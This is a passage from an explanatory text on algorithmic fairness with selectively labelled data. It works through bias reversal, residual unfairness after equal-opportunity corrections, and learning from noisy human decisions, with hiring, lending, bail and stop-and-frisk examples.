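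Rambachan and Roth argue that, on any sensible view of fairness, if a rule is unfair to a group, a rule that is harsher to that group and treats everyone else the same must be at least as unfair. Here, a program trained on unprejudiced decisions is harsher to B, the disfavoured group. So if a program trained on a prejudiced manager's records is unfair to B, it would have been at least as unfair had the manager not been prejudiced. Rambachan and Roth do not claim that the program trained on the prejudiced records is fair to B.

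In their 2019 draft, Rambachan and Roth concluded that taste-based discrimination "cannot be the fundamental source of unfairness" in this setting. The published version omits that sentence. The narrower comparison is sound for a fixed cutoff but not for a fixed number of jobs, because then A loses whatever B gains and the rest of the applicants are no longer treated the same. The comparison also covers only the program's decisions. The 100 people from B whom the manager wrongly turned away still don't have the job, and the new applicants who benefit may be different people.

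### When prejudice produces more records

Prejudice in police searches adds Black people to the records instead of keeping them out, but this does not reverse the result.

Suppose the 800 people in the example are pedestrians, A is white and B is Black, and the four chances are those of carrying contraband. These chances are far higher than real ones, but they keep the arithmetic the same. An officer searches white pedestrians whose chance is 0.5 or higher and Black pedestrians whose chance is 0.3 or higher. The officer finds contraband on 70% of the 200 white people searched and 60% of the 300 Black people searched. A program trained on these searches gives Black pedestrians the lower risk score. If the police then search everyone whose score reaches a fixed cutoff, they will search no more Black pedestrians, and possibly fewer, than if the officer had been unprejudiced.

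In the extreme case, an officer is so prejudiced that they search every Black pedestrian. Their judgement then has no effect on which Black people enter the records, so the success rate of those searches is the rate at which Black pedestrians carry contraband, which is 0.5 here.

The disfavoured group benefits in both settings, but prejudice has opposite effects on accuracy. In policing, it lowers the prediction for the group from 0.7 to 0.6, closer to the true rate of 0.5. In hiring, it raises the prediction from 0.7 to 0.8, further from the true rate. Rambachan and Roth therefore distinguish an algorithm's statistical bias, the gap between its prediction and the true average, from how favourably it treats a group. In hiring, greater prejudice increases both.

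New York's police records fit the policing version of this view. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) studied stops for suspected illegal weapon possession under the city's Stop, Question and Frisk program. In 2011 and 2012, officers found a weapon on 2.5% of the Black people they stopped for this reason and 11% of the white people. Much of that gap came from location, because police stopped people on weaker evidence in high-crime areas, where many residents were Black or Hispanic. After adjusting for place, time and other circumstances, Goel and colleagues estimated that 3.8% of white people stopped in the same situations as the Black suspects would have had a weapon. This suggests that officers stopped Black people on weaker evidence than white people, although the researchers could not tell whether the cause was dislike or mistaken beliefs.

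The researchers also trained a model on earlier stops and used it to rank later ones by the predicted chance of finding a weapon. The top 6% of stops accounted for half of the weapons found and had a smaller racial disparity than the stops as a whole. A model trained on apparently discriminatory records could therefore have made policing less discriminatory.

The finding is encouraging, but it does not test Theorem 1, which compares models trained on the records of more and less prejudiced officers. Goel and colleagues compared a model with the police. Under their proposed rule, officers would still first decide whom to stop in the usual way, and the model would then screen out the weak cases. They insisted on this order because they had trained the model only on people whom officers had stopped, and it might not work for anyone else.

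### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Testing the theorem itself would require otherwise identical records from officers with different levels of prejudice. Nobody has such records, so Rambachan and Roth simulated them. In the same exercise, they found that models trained to predict a search or a successful search inherit bias.

They used New York stop-and-frisk data from 2008 to 2013, which they describe as covering over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. The number of stops looks too high. Yearly counts from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2019) add up to about 3.1 million for those years, and Goel and colleagues counted 2.9 million from 2008 to 2012. The total doesn't affect the simulation, because it uses only stops of Black people and non-Hispanic white people that led to a search.

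Rambachan and Roth randomly split these searches in two. On one part, they used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate people's chances of carrying contraband. They applied the simulated officers' thresholds to the other part, and treated anyone below the threshold for their race as never having been searched.

Half of the cases always counted as searched, but the Black share of those searches varied from 80% to 95%. For comparison, figures from the NYCLU imply that Black people made up about 85% of the Black and white people police stopped from 2009 to 2012.

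The officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", represented unrecorded information. As the simulated prejudice increased, the model trained to predict contraband among those searched placed fewer Black people in the top half of predicted risk, while the models trained on the other two labels placed more. All three changed in the direction the theorems predict.

The simulation is a somewhat looser test of the theorem than it appears. The theorem moves only the bar for the disfavoured group, but the simulation kept the total number of searches fixed, so raising the Black share meant searching fewer white people, which raised the bar for them. By the logic of Theorem 1, that higher bar raises white people's predicted risk, which also pushes Black people down the ranking. The simulation therefore combines two effects and doesn't show how large either would be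 alone.

The officers' stated reasons are also an imperfect stand-in for what they noticed. Officers filled in the forms after the stop, and Goel and colleagues cite evidence that they followed "scripts of suspicion" to justify it. Because the reasons are on file, a police department building a real model could include them, as Goel and colleagues did. Bias reversal has less scope when the model has more of the officer's information.

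### Managers who make mistakes

So far, the manager has judged every applicant's chances perfectly. Rambachan and Roth also prove a version for managers who misjudge people at random. The manager now hires when

m + ε ≥ c + τR,

where ε is the error in the manager's assessment. A positive error makes an applicant look better than they are. Greater prejudice still raises the program's prediction for B, or leaves it unchanged, provided that the errors meet two conditions.

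One condition is that, among applicants with the same résumé and group, the manager's error is unrelated to what came up in the interview or to how the person would later perform. A manager who systematically misread nervous applicants would violate it.

The other condition is that the errors have an increasing hazard. The hazard at a given size of error is the density of errors at that size divided by the share of errors at least that large. A weak applicant needs a larger error in their favour than a strong one to reach the bar. When the bar rises slightly, each applicant's chance of getting in falls by a proportion that depends on the hazard at the error they need. With an increasing hazard, the weak applicant's chance falls by a larger proportion, so the accepted pool shifts towards strong applicants, as it did without errors.

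Errors that follow the bell curve satisfy this condition, but errors that are usually small and in rare cases enormous may not. With such errors, a very high bar could admit mainly people whom the manager had greatly overrated, and raising it further could make the pool weaker.

The result therefore covers ordinary human inaccuracy, but not every way of being unfair. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that other kinds of discrimination, such as reliance on stereotypes, might lead to different conclusions. They also mention a decision-maker whose predictions are noisier for one group than for another. Suppose a manager had no dislike of B, so that τ was zero, but was bad at judging B applicants in interviews. The manager would pick out strong candidates from B less reliably, so B's hires could perform less well than A's, and the program would then score B lower because of the manager's poor judgment.

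### An advantage based on an error

In hiring, bias reversal helps B applicants because the program overestimates them. It scores new B applicants at 0.8, although their true average is 0.5 and they have not been through the interview the old manager used to choose hires.

The error will probably be noticed. If the firm gives all 300 new jobs to B based on the scores, about 150 of those people, or half, will do well. These new employees are typical of the people who have always applied, but someone comparing them with earlier B employees, 80% of whom succeeded, might conclude that the group had got worse or that the program had lowered standards to favour it.

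The advantage may not last, either. Suppose the firm adds the new results to its records and retrains the program. It now has 400 employees from B, of whom 230 did well, a rate of 0.575. A's rate is still 0.7, because the firm's only employees from A are still the ones the manager picked. The program would then give all of the next 300 jobs to applicants from A.

A firm that uses the scores only to decide whom to interview will make fewer bad hires, because the interviewer can still recognize weak applicants. But if the interviewer is the same prejudiced manager, B applicants will get more interviews and still face the bar of 0.7.

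An algorithm can also treat B better without an inflated score. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used bail decisions in New York City to build algorithms that both eliminated discrimination, as they define it, and predicted misconduct more accurately, partly by correcting for the missing outcomes.

### Too few records to learn from

Theorem 1 describes the prediction a program would make with unlimited data. In hiring, lending and admissions, however, prejudice raises the disfavoured group's success rate by keeping most of its members out. Stronger prejudice should therefore produce a larger effect but leave fewer records from which a program could learn it.

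A smaller firm might have 20 applicants from each group, in the same proportions as before. Its manager hires ten people from A and five from B. Each of the five has a 0.8 chance of performing well, but there is about a one in four chance that three or fewer will. B's measured success rate would then be 0.6 or lower, below the 0.7 that the firm could expect from A. Many statistical methods also guard against chance results by pulling the estimates for small groups towards the overall average, which would reduce B's advantage even if its hires performed well.

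The theorem also applies only to résumés for which the manager hired at least some B applicants. For the rest, the program has to extrapolate from other people, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that the result will not necessarily be correct. It could be too high or too low for B applicants, depending on the method and on who else is in the data.

Rambachan and Roth say that limited data deserves further attention, though their simulation suggests that the result still holds. This offers only limited reassurance about hiring, because the simulation was about police searches, where prejudice adds records on the disfavoured group. At least 80% of the simulated searches were of Black people, so the program had plenty of Black cases to learn from. A program trained on a prejudiced manager's hiring decisions may have only a handful of cases from the disfavoured group.

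### What the employer earns

Firms also consider profit when they choose a model. In *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, Jin (2022) asked whether a firm would earn more from a model that reverses prejudice or one that inherits it.

In Jin's model, a prejudiced human first decides which applicants from a disadvantaged group to hire. A firm, which may have no connection with that person, then obtains the records and uses them to score new applicants from the same group. It can train on whether the people hired turned out to be qualified, which reverses the prejudice, or on whether the human hired each applicant, which passes the prejudice on. It gains v for each qualified person it hires and loses u for each unqualified one. The firm treats the score s as the applicant's chance of being qualified, and hires when

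s·v − (1 − s)·u > 0,

or in other words when s is greater than u/(u + v).

Jin proves that profit from the model trained on qualification falls steadily as the human's prejudice increases, because greater prejudice inflates the scores and the firm hires more people who aren't worth hiring. Profit from the model trained on past acceptance first rises and then falls. This model accepts nearly everyone if the human strongly favoured the group, and hardly anyone if the human was extremely prejudiced. The two models are equally profitable at some level of prejudice between these extremes. The model trained on qualification earns more below that level and less above it.

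Jin's simulations use a gain of 5 for each qualified hire and a loss of 6 for each unqualified one, so the firm hires anyone with a score above 6/11, or about 0.55. Half of the 400 applicants from B are qualified. Hiring all 400 would gain 1,000 and lose 1,200, for a net loss of 200, while hiring nobody would earn nothing.

| Bar the manager set for B | Score trained on performance | Firm's profit | Score trained on acceptance | Firm's profit |
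|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | −200 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −200 | 0.75 | −200 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −200 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | −200 | 0.25 | 0 |

With identical résumés, the firm can only hire everyone or no one, so profits jump instead of changing smoothly. The later fall in profit from the acceptance model is also missing, because it happens when a model begins to reject people whose résumés make them worth hiring, and this example has no such people. But the table still shows the reversing model doing better at the top and the inheriting model further down. The inheriting model is already ahead at a bar of 0.5, where the manager has no prejudice. Jin's theorem establishes a single crossing point, but the crossing can come while the manager still favours the group.

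The result depends on several assumptions. Hiring every applicant must lose money. Qualified people must tend to have better résumés and better interviews, and at any given level of prejudice, the model trained on qualification must give better résumés higher scores. Jin also assumes that, when prejudice is high, the applicants whom only the reversing model would accept are not qualified often enough to be worth hiring. Jin knows of no continuous distribution that violates this last assumption, but does not prove that none exists. Jin's economic model has only one firm and leaves out the favoured group.

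Within those limits, Jin identifies an obstacle to bias reversal. Where past prejudice was strongest, the model that favours B costs the firm the most, and a firm that looks only at its profits may prefer the model that shuts B out. Both of Jin's scores rise with the quality of the résumé, so they rank applicants from the disadvantaged group in the same order and differ only in how far down the list the firm hires. The firm's preference therefore has little to do with which model is better at recognizing good applicants. The firm loses money with the reversing model because it doesn't correct for the inflated scores. If it noticed that many of its new employees were performing poorly and required a higher score, it could earn as much with that model as with the other.

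## The view that fairness corrections leave the old harm in place

Rambachan and Roth limit their results to programs trained "naively", with no adjustment for selection and no added fairness rule. A firm that knows its old manager was prejudiced could instead set separate cut-offs for A and B so that the program passes a fairness test on the firm's records.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that a model adjusted to be fair among previously accepted applicants can still be unfair among all the applicants it goes on to judge. They call this problem residual unfairness. Under conditions they specify, the model disadvantages the same group as the old decision-maker did.

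### Equal opportunity

The fairness test comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A program satisfies equal opportunity if it accepts qualified people at the same rate in every group. "Qualified" means that the person really would do the job well or repay the loan, however their application looks. If Ŷ is 1 when the program accepts someone, the requirement is

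P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group B).

Hardt and colleagues preferred equal opportunity to demographic parity, the rule that a program must accept the same share of each group. A firm could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully among applicants from group A and accepting applicants from group B at random, which would do little for the qualified members of B. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate program if a larger share of one group is qualified, while equal opportunity always allows one. Equalized odds, a stricter criterion, also requires equal acceptance rates among unqualified people.

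The method proposed by Hardt and colleagues changes how the firm uses the program's scores, not the program itself. The firm picks an acceptance rate for qualified people and finds the cut-off in each group that produces it. If many people share the same score, the firm can hold a lottery among those at the cut-off to match the rate exactly. To do this, the firm must know how the scores of qualified people are distributed in each group. The researchers assume the firm has data showing this, but under selective labels it has such data only for the people its manager accepted.

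Kallus and Zhou measure departures from equal opportunity with the "inequity of opportunity." Here, this is the acceptance rate of qualified people from A minus that of qualified people from B, so a positive number means that B is worse off. The firm can calculate it for the accepted pool, but its value among all applicants is the one that matters to them.

The disparity among accepted people can be very different from the disparity in the whole population. Everyone the old manager accepted got the job, so the manager's acceptance rate for qualified people in that pool is 100% in both groups, however high the bar for B was. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that, for any decision-maker, zero disparity among accepted people doesn't guarantee zero disparity in the population. Their proof covers equal opportunity and two other fairness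 measures. They study programs that make repeated decisions and learn from the results. Such a program might reduce the disparity among accepted people by changing whom it accepts, while the disparity in the population persists.

### A correction that harms group B

Suppose the firm's files now contain every applicant's chance of performing well, as a score of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Each group has 100 applicants at each score. The manager is less choosy than before and accepts members of A who score at least 0.4 and members of B who score at least 0.6, so the prejudice penalty is still 0.2. The program scores everyone correctly, including the kinds of people the manager never hired. Because the manager selects on recorded features, no unrecorded information can cause bias reversal.

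| Score | Qualified applicants in each group | Qualified people in A's pool | Qualified people in B's pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 200 | 180 | 140 |

The firm sets A's new cut-off at 0.6, which accepts 140 of the 180 qualified people from A in the pool, or 7/9. The same cut-off would accept all 140 qualified people from B in the pool, so the program would appear to favour B. To satisfy equal opportunity on the pool, the firm has to lower the acceptance rate for qualified people from B to 7/9. It accepts everyone from B with a score of 0.8, but only 13 in every 27 of those with a score of 0.6.

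Now the firm applies these cut-offs to 800 new applicants who resemble the old ones. Each group has 200 qualified applicants. The program accepts 140 of them (70%) from A and about 109 (54%) from B. The inequity of opportunity is zero in the pool but about 16 percentage points among the applicants.

In this example, the correction creates the whole gap. With a single cut-off of 0.6, the program would have accepted 70% of qualified applicants from each group. The old manager accepted 90% of qualified applicants from A and 70% from B. The single cut-off would have closed that 20-point gap, but the correction brings most of it back.

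### Disparate benefit of the doubt

Kallus and Zhou's Proposition 1 gives the size of the gap. For a cut-off t, let F_A^pool(t) be the share of qualified people in A's pool who score below t, and who would therefore be wrongly rejected. Let F_A^all(t) be the same share among all qualified applicants from A. The difference is

Δ_A(t) = F_A^pool(t) − F_A^all(t).

This is the change in the acceptance rate of qualified people from A when the firm moves from the pool to all applicants. It is negative if the rate falls. Δ_B is the same quantity for B. If t_A and t_B are the corrected cut-offs, then

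inequity of opportunity among all applicants = Δ_A(t_A) − Δ_B(t_B).

To see why, note that the corrected program rejects the same share of qualified people in both pools. Call that share q. Among all applicants, the inequity is

(1 − F_A^all(t_A)) − (1 − F_B^all(t_B)) = F_B^all(t_B) − F_A^all(t_A).

Adding and subtracting q on the right-hand side gives Δ_A(t_A) − Δ_B(t_B). In the example, the acceptance rate falls from 77.8% to 70% for A and to 54.4% for B. These falls of 7.8 and 23.3 points differ by 15.6 points (after rounding), which is the inequity.

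B's rate falls further because the manager gave A more benefit of the doubt. A's pool includes people with a score of 0.4, some of whom turned out to be qualified, but the manager never gave B applicants with that score a chance. Kallus and Zhou call this disparate benefit of the doubt and describe a lender who "dug deeper into the pile" of creditworthy applicants from one group than from the other.

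Proposition 2 covers a strong version of this. Suppose that, at every cut-off t,

F_A^pool(t) ≥ F_A^all(t) and F_B^pool(t) ≤ F_B^all(t),

and that at least one of these is a strict inequality somewhere. In words, the qualified people in A's pool have lower scores overall than A's qualified applicants, while those in B's pool have higher scores overall than B's. Then Δ_A is never negative and Δ_B is never positive. By Proposition 1, no equal-opportunity correction based on the pool can leave B better off than A, and at least one leaves B worse off.

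That would be a strange way to hire. A manager who wants good employees will usually favour high scores in both groups, even if the bar for B is higher. Kallus and Zhou recognize this, and their Proposition 4 needs only a weaker condition. There must be a range of cut-offs in which

Δ_A(t) > Δ_B(t′) for every t and t′ in the range.

Proposition 1 implies that if both corrected cut-offs lie in that range, qualified members of B have a lower acceptance rate than qualified members of A. The example satisfies the condition for cut-offs above 0.4 and up to 0.8.

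| Lowest score accepted | Qualified A accepted, pool | Qualified A accepted, all applicants | Qualified B accepted, pool | Qualified B accepted, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 78% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 40% | 57% | 40% |

In the last two rows, A's rate never falls by more than 8 points, and B's always falls by at least 17.

The first row shows a different difficulty. If the firm accepted members of A with scores of 0.4 or higher, it would have to accept every qualified person in B's pool. It could do so with a threshold for B of 0.4, which would be fair, or 0.6, which would repeat the old manager's decisions exactly. Both thresholds look perfect on the records because nobody in B's pool scored 0.4.

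Kallus and Zhou compare the groups under one decision-maker, but don't ask what happens as that person becomes more prejudiced. The example suggests an answer if we vary the manager's bar for B while keeping the manager's bar for A at 0.4 and A's new cut-off at 0.6.

| Manager's bar for B | Prejudice penalty (τ) | Members of B accepted after the correction | Qualified B applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
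| 0.2 | −0.2 | All at 0.6 and 0.8, 7/18 of those at 0.4 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 0 | All at 0.6 and 0.8 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | All at 0.8, 13/27 of those at 0.6 | 54% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 7/9 of those at 0.8 | 31% |

The rate for A is 70% in every row. The more prejudiced the manager was, the worse the corrected program treats B. This is bias inheritance, even though the program predicts performance and every score is right. If the manager favoured B, as in the first row, the correction disadvantages A.

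### Unequal pools without prejudice

Kallus and Zhou illustrate their theory with 100,000 simulated loan applicants from two equally large classes. The underprivileged class has fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. The simulated lender approves applicants at random, and the same kind of formula determines each applicant's chance of approval and chance of repaying.

They then compared cut-offs chosen from the approved loans with cut-offs chosen from everyone's outcomes. For any cut-off for the privileged class, the matching cut-off for the underprivileged class was higher when they used only the approved loans. If the correction equalized the acceptance rate of creditworthy people in the approved pool at any level from 58% to 95%, the underprivileged class did worse in the full population.

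This lender approves applicants according to their chance of repaying, whichever class they belong to, so it applies no prejudice penalty in Becker's sense. The underprivileged class does worse because its members start with lower scores, so the same lending policy removes a different part of each class from the records. Disparate benefit of the doubt therefore comes from differences in the applicant pool, and finding it doesn't prove that anyone was prejudiced.

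Kallus and Zhou illustrate this with data on accepted credit-card holders, treating people below the median age, about 32, as the protected group. They hid some of the cardholders and examined corrections based on the rest. When they hid the tenth with the lowest incomes, the corrections disadvantaged younger people, but when they hid the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, older people were disadvantaged instead. Neither rule used age. A firm therefore can't assume that a correction will always err against the group it is worried about, and it needs to know how its records came to leave people out.

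### Stop-and-frisk after a correction

The disfavoured group also remains worse off in policing, where prejudice brings more of its members into the records. Suppose the scores are chances of carrying contraband, and an officer searches white pedestrians who score at least 0.6 and Black pedestrians who score at least 0.4. The records contain 60 innocent white people and 120 innocent Black people. A program that searches white pedestrians only if they score 0.8 targets 20 of those 60, or a third. To match that rate, it can target 40 of the 120 innocent Black people by searching every Black pedestrian who scores 0.8 and half of those who score 0.6. But each group of pedestrians includes 200 innocent people, so the program targets 10% of innocent white pedestrians and 20% of innocent Black pedestrians.

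Kallus and Zhou looked for this effect in New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model on stops for suspected weapon possession to predict whether a person was innocent, meaning a search would not find a weapon. Goel and colleagues had suggested using such a model to screen out weak cases after officers had chosen whom to stop. Kallus and Zhou instead supposed that the police would use it to decide whom to target in the city at large.

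They adjusted the model so that it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the stop records. They then estimated the rates for the city's population.

| Group | Innocent people targeted, stop records | Innocent people targeted, city estimate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

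Equalized odds reduced the differences between groups but did not remove them. The rate was 14% for every group in the records, but in the city it was 15% for white people and 22% for white Hispanic people.

No one has data on how the whole city would have fared under the model, so the estimates rest on assumptions. Kallus and Zhou used census survey data to weight the stops to match the city's population, giving more weight to stops of people whose race and police precinct were underrepresented in the records. They assumed that people of the same race in the same precinct had the same mix of other recorded features, whether or not police had stopped them. They also assumed that whether police stopped someone depended only on recorded features.

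The assumption about people in the same precinct is hard to believe. The other details include 30 indicators of why an officer was suspicious, and people the police left alone probably gave them fewer reasons for suspicion. The estimates are therefore not reliable forecasts of how many innocent New Yorkers the model would target. They better support the narrower claim that police stops are distributed differently across precincts than city residents are, and that this difference alone can undo an equal-opportunity correction.

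Evidence from New York's bail courts suggests that the problem can also be small. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, studied 595,186 cases that the courts had assigned to 268 judges more or less at random. No judge released everyone, so they extrapolated from the judges with high release rates to estimate how often defendants would have misbehaved if all had been released. They trained an algorithm on released defendants and found that it recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The gap was 1.2 points smaller when they measured it only among released defendants, so the records understated the harm to Black defendants, but not by much.

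Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) reported similar evidence in a draft of *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, their paper on bail algorithms, which was published in 2025. Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the algorithm's average squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed its measured discrimination. They also got similar results when they built their non-discriminatory algorithm using only released defendants.

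One likely reason is that New York judges released about 73% of defendants, so the accepted pool contained most of them. A firm that hires one applicant in fifty has much less reason to expect the people it hires to resemble its applicants as a whole.

### When the correction works

Kallus and Zhou's Proposition 7 describes a case with no residual unfairness. If acceptance depends only on group membership and chance, the people accepted from each group are typical of that group, so a correction that works on those accepted also works on everyone. A manager who filled jobs by lottery but gave members of group B fewer tickets would produce records like this. Such crude prejudice can greatly harm the people it excludes, even though the correction still works.

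In the original example, where all the résumés are identical, equal opportunity is also fair, both to all the applicants and to those in the pool. The uncorrected program gave all 300 new jobs to group B. The corrected program has to accept the same share of qualified people from each group. Since it can't distinguish between members of the same group, it gives each group 150 jobs by lottery.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, show that an equal-opportunity rule can make a program more accurate. In one of their models, the data on A are complete, but each qualified member of B has the same chance of being left out. Suppose 400 people from B have promising résumés and 300 of them are qualified. If three-quarters of the qualified people are left out, the records contain 75 qualified and 100 unqualified people from this group. A program trained to minimize its errors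 on these records will learn to reject everyone from B with a promising résumé.

Equal opportunity prevents this. A program that rejected every qualified person from B would also have to reject every qualified person from A, which would cause many errors on the larger group. Blum and Stangl prove that the most accurate program satisfying equal opportunity on the biased data is also the most accurate on the true population. In this model, the result holds no matter how many qualified members of B are missing, provided that B is less than half of the population and that the best possible program errs on less than a third of people.

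Proposition 1 explains why this doesn't contradict Kallus and Zhou. If qualified people go missing regardless of their features, those who remain have the same mix of scores as those who are missing, so Δ_B is zero. Δ_A is also zero because nobody from A is missing. Since both are zero, there is no residual unfairness.

The disagreement is about which people are missing from the data. Blum and Stangl suggest that qualified people might be absent for cultural reasons or because they have other options. Their assumption could fit people who never apply, but it doesn't fit a manager who holds group B to a higher standard, because the manager rejects the qualified people with the lowest scores and keeps those with the highest. Blum and Stangl also assume that both groups have the same share of qualified people, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic in some settings.

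### How the same records can help or harm group B

Kallus and Zhou's result and bias reversal both start from the fact that when B faces a higher bar, the members of B who get in are stronger than typical members of B. The two seem to conflict because a program trained on prejudiced decisions harms B in the first and helps B in the second. If the accepted members are stronger in ways that the files don't record, the program overestimates other members of B with similar files, and its predictions for B rise. If the firm uses the accepted pool to set cut-offs, B's strong pool makes it look too easy for B to qualify, and B's cut-off rises.

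A single set of records can produce both effects. Suppose each group has 300 applicants with weak résumés and 300 with strong ones. Interviews show that equal numbers of the applicants with weak résumés have chances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and equal numbers of those with strong résumés have chances of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The files contain only the résumé and the group. The manager again accepts members of A whose chance is at least 0.4 and members of B whose chance is at least 0.6.

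| Résumé | True average | Program's prediction for A | Program's prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Strong | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

If the firm hires everyone with a prediction of at least 0.6, it takes everyone from B but only the applicants with strong résumés from A. It therefore accepts 100% of qualified applicants from B and 60% of those from A, which is bias reversal.

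Now suppose the firm applies an equal-opportunity correction, still accepting everyone from A with a strong résumé. This accepts 180 of the 280 qualified people in A's pool, or 64%. B's pool contains 200 qualified people, 140 of whom have strong résumés. Accepting all 140 would give B a rate of 70%, so the firm turns away about 8% of B applicants with strong résumés by lottery, along with everyone from B with a weak one. Among all qualified applicants, it now accepts 60% from A and 55% from B.

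If the manager had been unprejudiced, both methods would have accepted 60% of qualified applicants from each group. The manager's prejudice therefore helps new B applicants if the firm uses one cut-off for everyone, and harms them if it corrects the cut-offs using the pool.

B's inflated predictions do not protect B from the correction, because the correction depends only on the order of the scores within each group. In this example, B's predictions are 0.1 higher than A's for both kinds of résumé. Subtracting 0.1 from every B prediction would lower B's corrected cut-off by 0.1 and would not change any hiring decision.

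## Whether past decisions contain enough chance to learn from

So far, the manager has mostly applied the same bar to every member of a group. Real recruiters are less consistent. De Silva and Thesmar, who study stock analysts' earnings forecasts, call human judgement noisy because two people with the same information may reach quite different decisions. In hiring, decision noise is variation in hiring decisions that is unrelated to the applicant's merit. It may come from the weather, a football result or which recruiter picks up the file.

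Bo Cowgill of Columbia Business School argues that algorithms can learn from noise, or inconsistency, in human decisions. "A noisy human is an unwitting experimentalist", as he put it in Poets&Quants' *2020 Best 40 Under 40 Professors* (2020). If a prejudiced recruiter always rejects a certain kind of applicant, the records never show how good those applicants are. If the recruiter sometimes lets one through on a whim, the records contain some evidence against the prejudice.

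### Cowgill's model

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) turns this argument into a model. A recruiter has two candidates and can interview only one. The candidate called Type 1 would pass the interview with probability p₁, and Type 0 with the lower probability p₀. The recruiter knows both probabilities and earns a bonus r if the chosen candidate passes, but also gets a private satisfaction, b, from choosing Type 0. A random shock η (the Greek letter eta), which averages zero, makes Type 1 more or less appealing on the day. The recruiter picks Type 1 when

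r·p₁ + η > r·p₀ + b.

This is the same as η > b − r(p₁ − p₀), so the shock has to exceed the part of the prejudice that the bonus doesn't offset. Let q be the probability that it does, which is how often the recruiter picks the better candidate. Cowgill considers recruiters for whom q is at most a half.

Engineers then receive a dataset showing each candidate's type and an outcome, which is 1 if the candidate passed the interview and 0 otherwise. People whom the recruiter never interviewed therefore count as failures, as they do under the "accepted and successful" label. With enough data, the program predicts q·p₁ for Type 1 and (1 − q)·p₀ for Type 0. It always picks the type with the higher prediction, so it picks Type 1 when

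q·p₁ > (1 − q)·p₀, or equivalently q > p₀/(p₀ + p₁).

Suppose p₁ is 0.6 and p₀ is 0.3. The threshold is 0.3/0.9, so the recruiter must have picked the better candidate more than a third of the time.

| How often the recruiter picks Type 1 (q) | Prediction for Type 1 | Prediction for Type 0 | Passes per 1,000 interviews, recruiter | Passes per 1,000 interviews, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 300 | 300 |
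| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 360 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 420 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 450 | 600 |

If a recruiter's decisions contain no noise, a program trained on them repeats the recruiter's prejudice exactly. With a little noise, the program does worse than the recruiter, because the recruiter interviewed some Type 1 candidates by accident and the program interviews none. Once the noise exceeds a threshold, the program picks the better candidate every time.

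This is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's theorem that the "accepted and successful" label passes prejudice on, because they compare programs trained on the decisions of more and less prejudiced people, while Cowgill compares a program with the person it replaces. Here, a stronger prejudice lowers q and with it the program's prediction for Type 1, but the program can still treat Type 1 better than the recruiter did.

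Even then, the program underrates Type 1. When q is 0.4, it predicts a ratio of 4 to 3, although Type 1 is twice as likely to pass. The ratio is right only if q is 0.5, which is equivalent to the recruiter choosing at random. The result also depends on the disfavoured candidates being better than the others. If both types were equally good, the threshold would be 0.5, and no recruiter in the model could exceed it.

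### How much noise is enough

Cowgill concludes that a program needs only a little noise to correct a large bias. This is true if "large" means that the rejected candidates were much better. With p₁ at 0.9 and p₀ at 0.1, the threshold falls from a third to a tenth. But a stronger dislike takes more noise to correct. Suppose the bonus is 1, which makes Type 1's 0.3 advantage in the chance of passing worth 0.3 to the recruiter. If b is 0.5, the recruiter picks Type 1 when the shock exceeds 0.2, but if b is 0.8, the shock must exceed 0.5. For the second recruiter to pick Type 1 as often as the first, the shocks would have to be two and a half times as large.

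The threshold also depends on counting everyone who had no interview as a failure, because Cowgill assumes that the dataset doesn't record who was interviewed. If it did, and the engineers trained only on interviewed candidates, they would find pass rates of 0.6 and 0.3 for any q above zero, as long as enough Type 1 candidates had been interviewed to measure their rate reliably.

The usual tests score a program by how often it agrees with past decisions, so engineers who rely on them may reject the most useful data. A program that overrules a prejudiced recruiter agrees with the recruiter at most half the time, so it looks like a poor fit. For a similar reason, Cowgill suggests that experts' decisions may make worse training data than those of less skilled people, if experts are more consistent and no less biased.

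All this assumes that the shocks are unrelated to the candidates' quality and that the recruiter sees nothing else that is missing from the data. If the recruiter's apparent whims were responses to something promising in an interview, the Type 1 candidates who got through would be better than the other Type 1 candidates. Cowgill also concedes that recruiters may be inconsistent about some things and not others. They may vary in how they treat a candidate's degree subject or grades, but treat race or sex too consistently for an algorithm to learn to correct the bias.

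### A field experiment with software engineers

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a program of this kind at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained the program on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive an offer. As in the model, applicants recruiters had never interviewed counted as failures.

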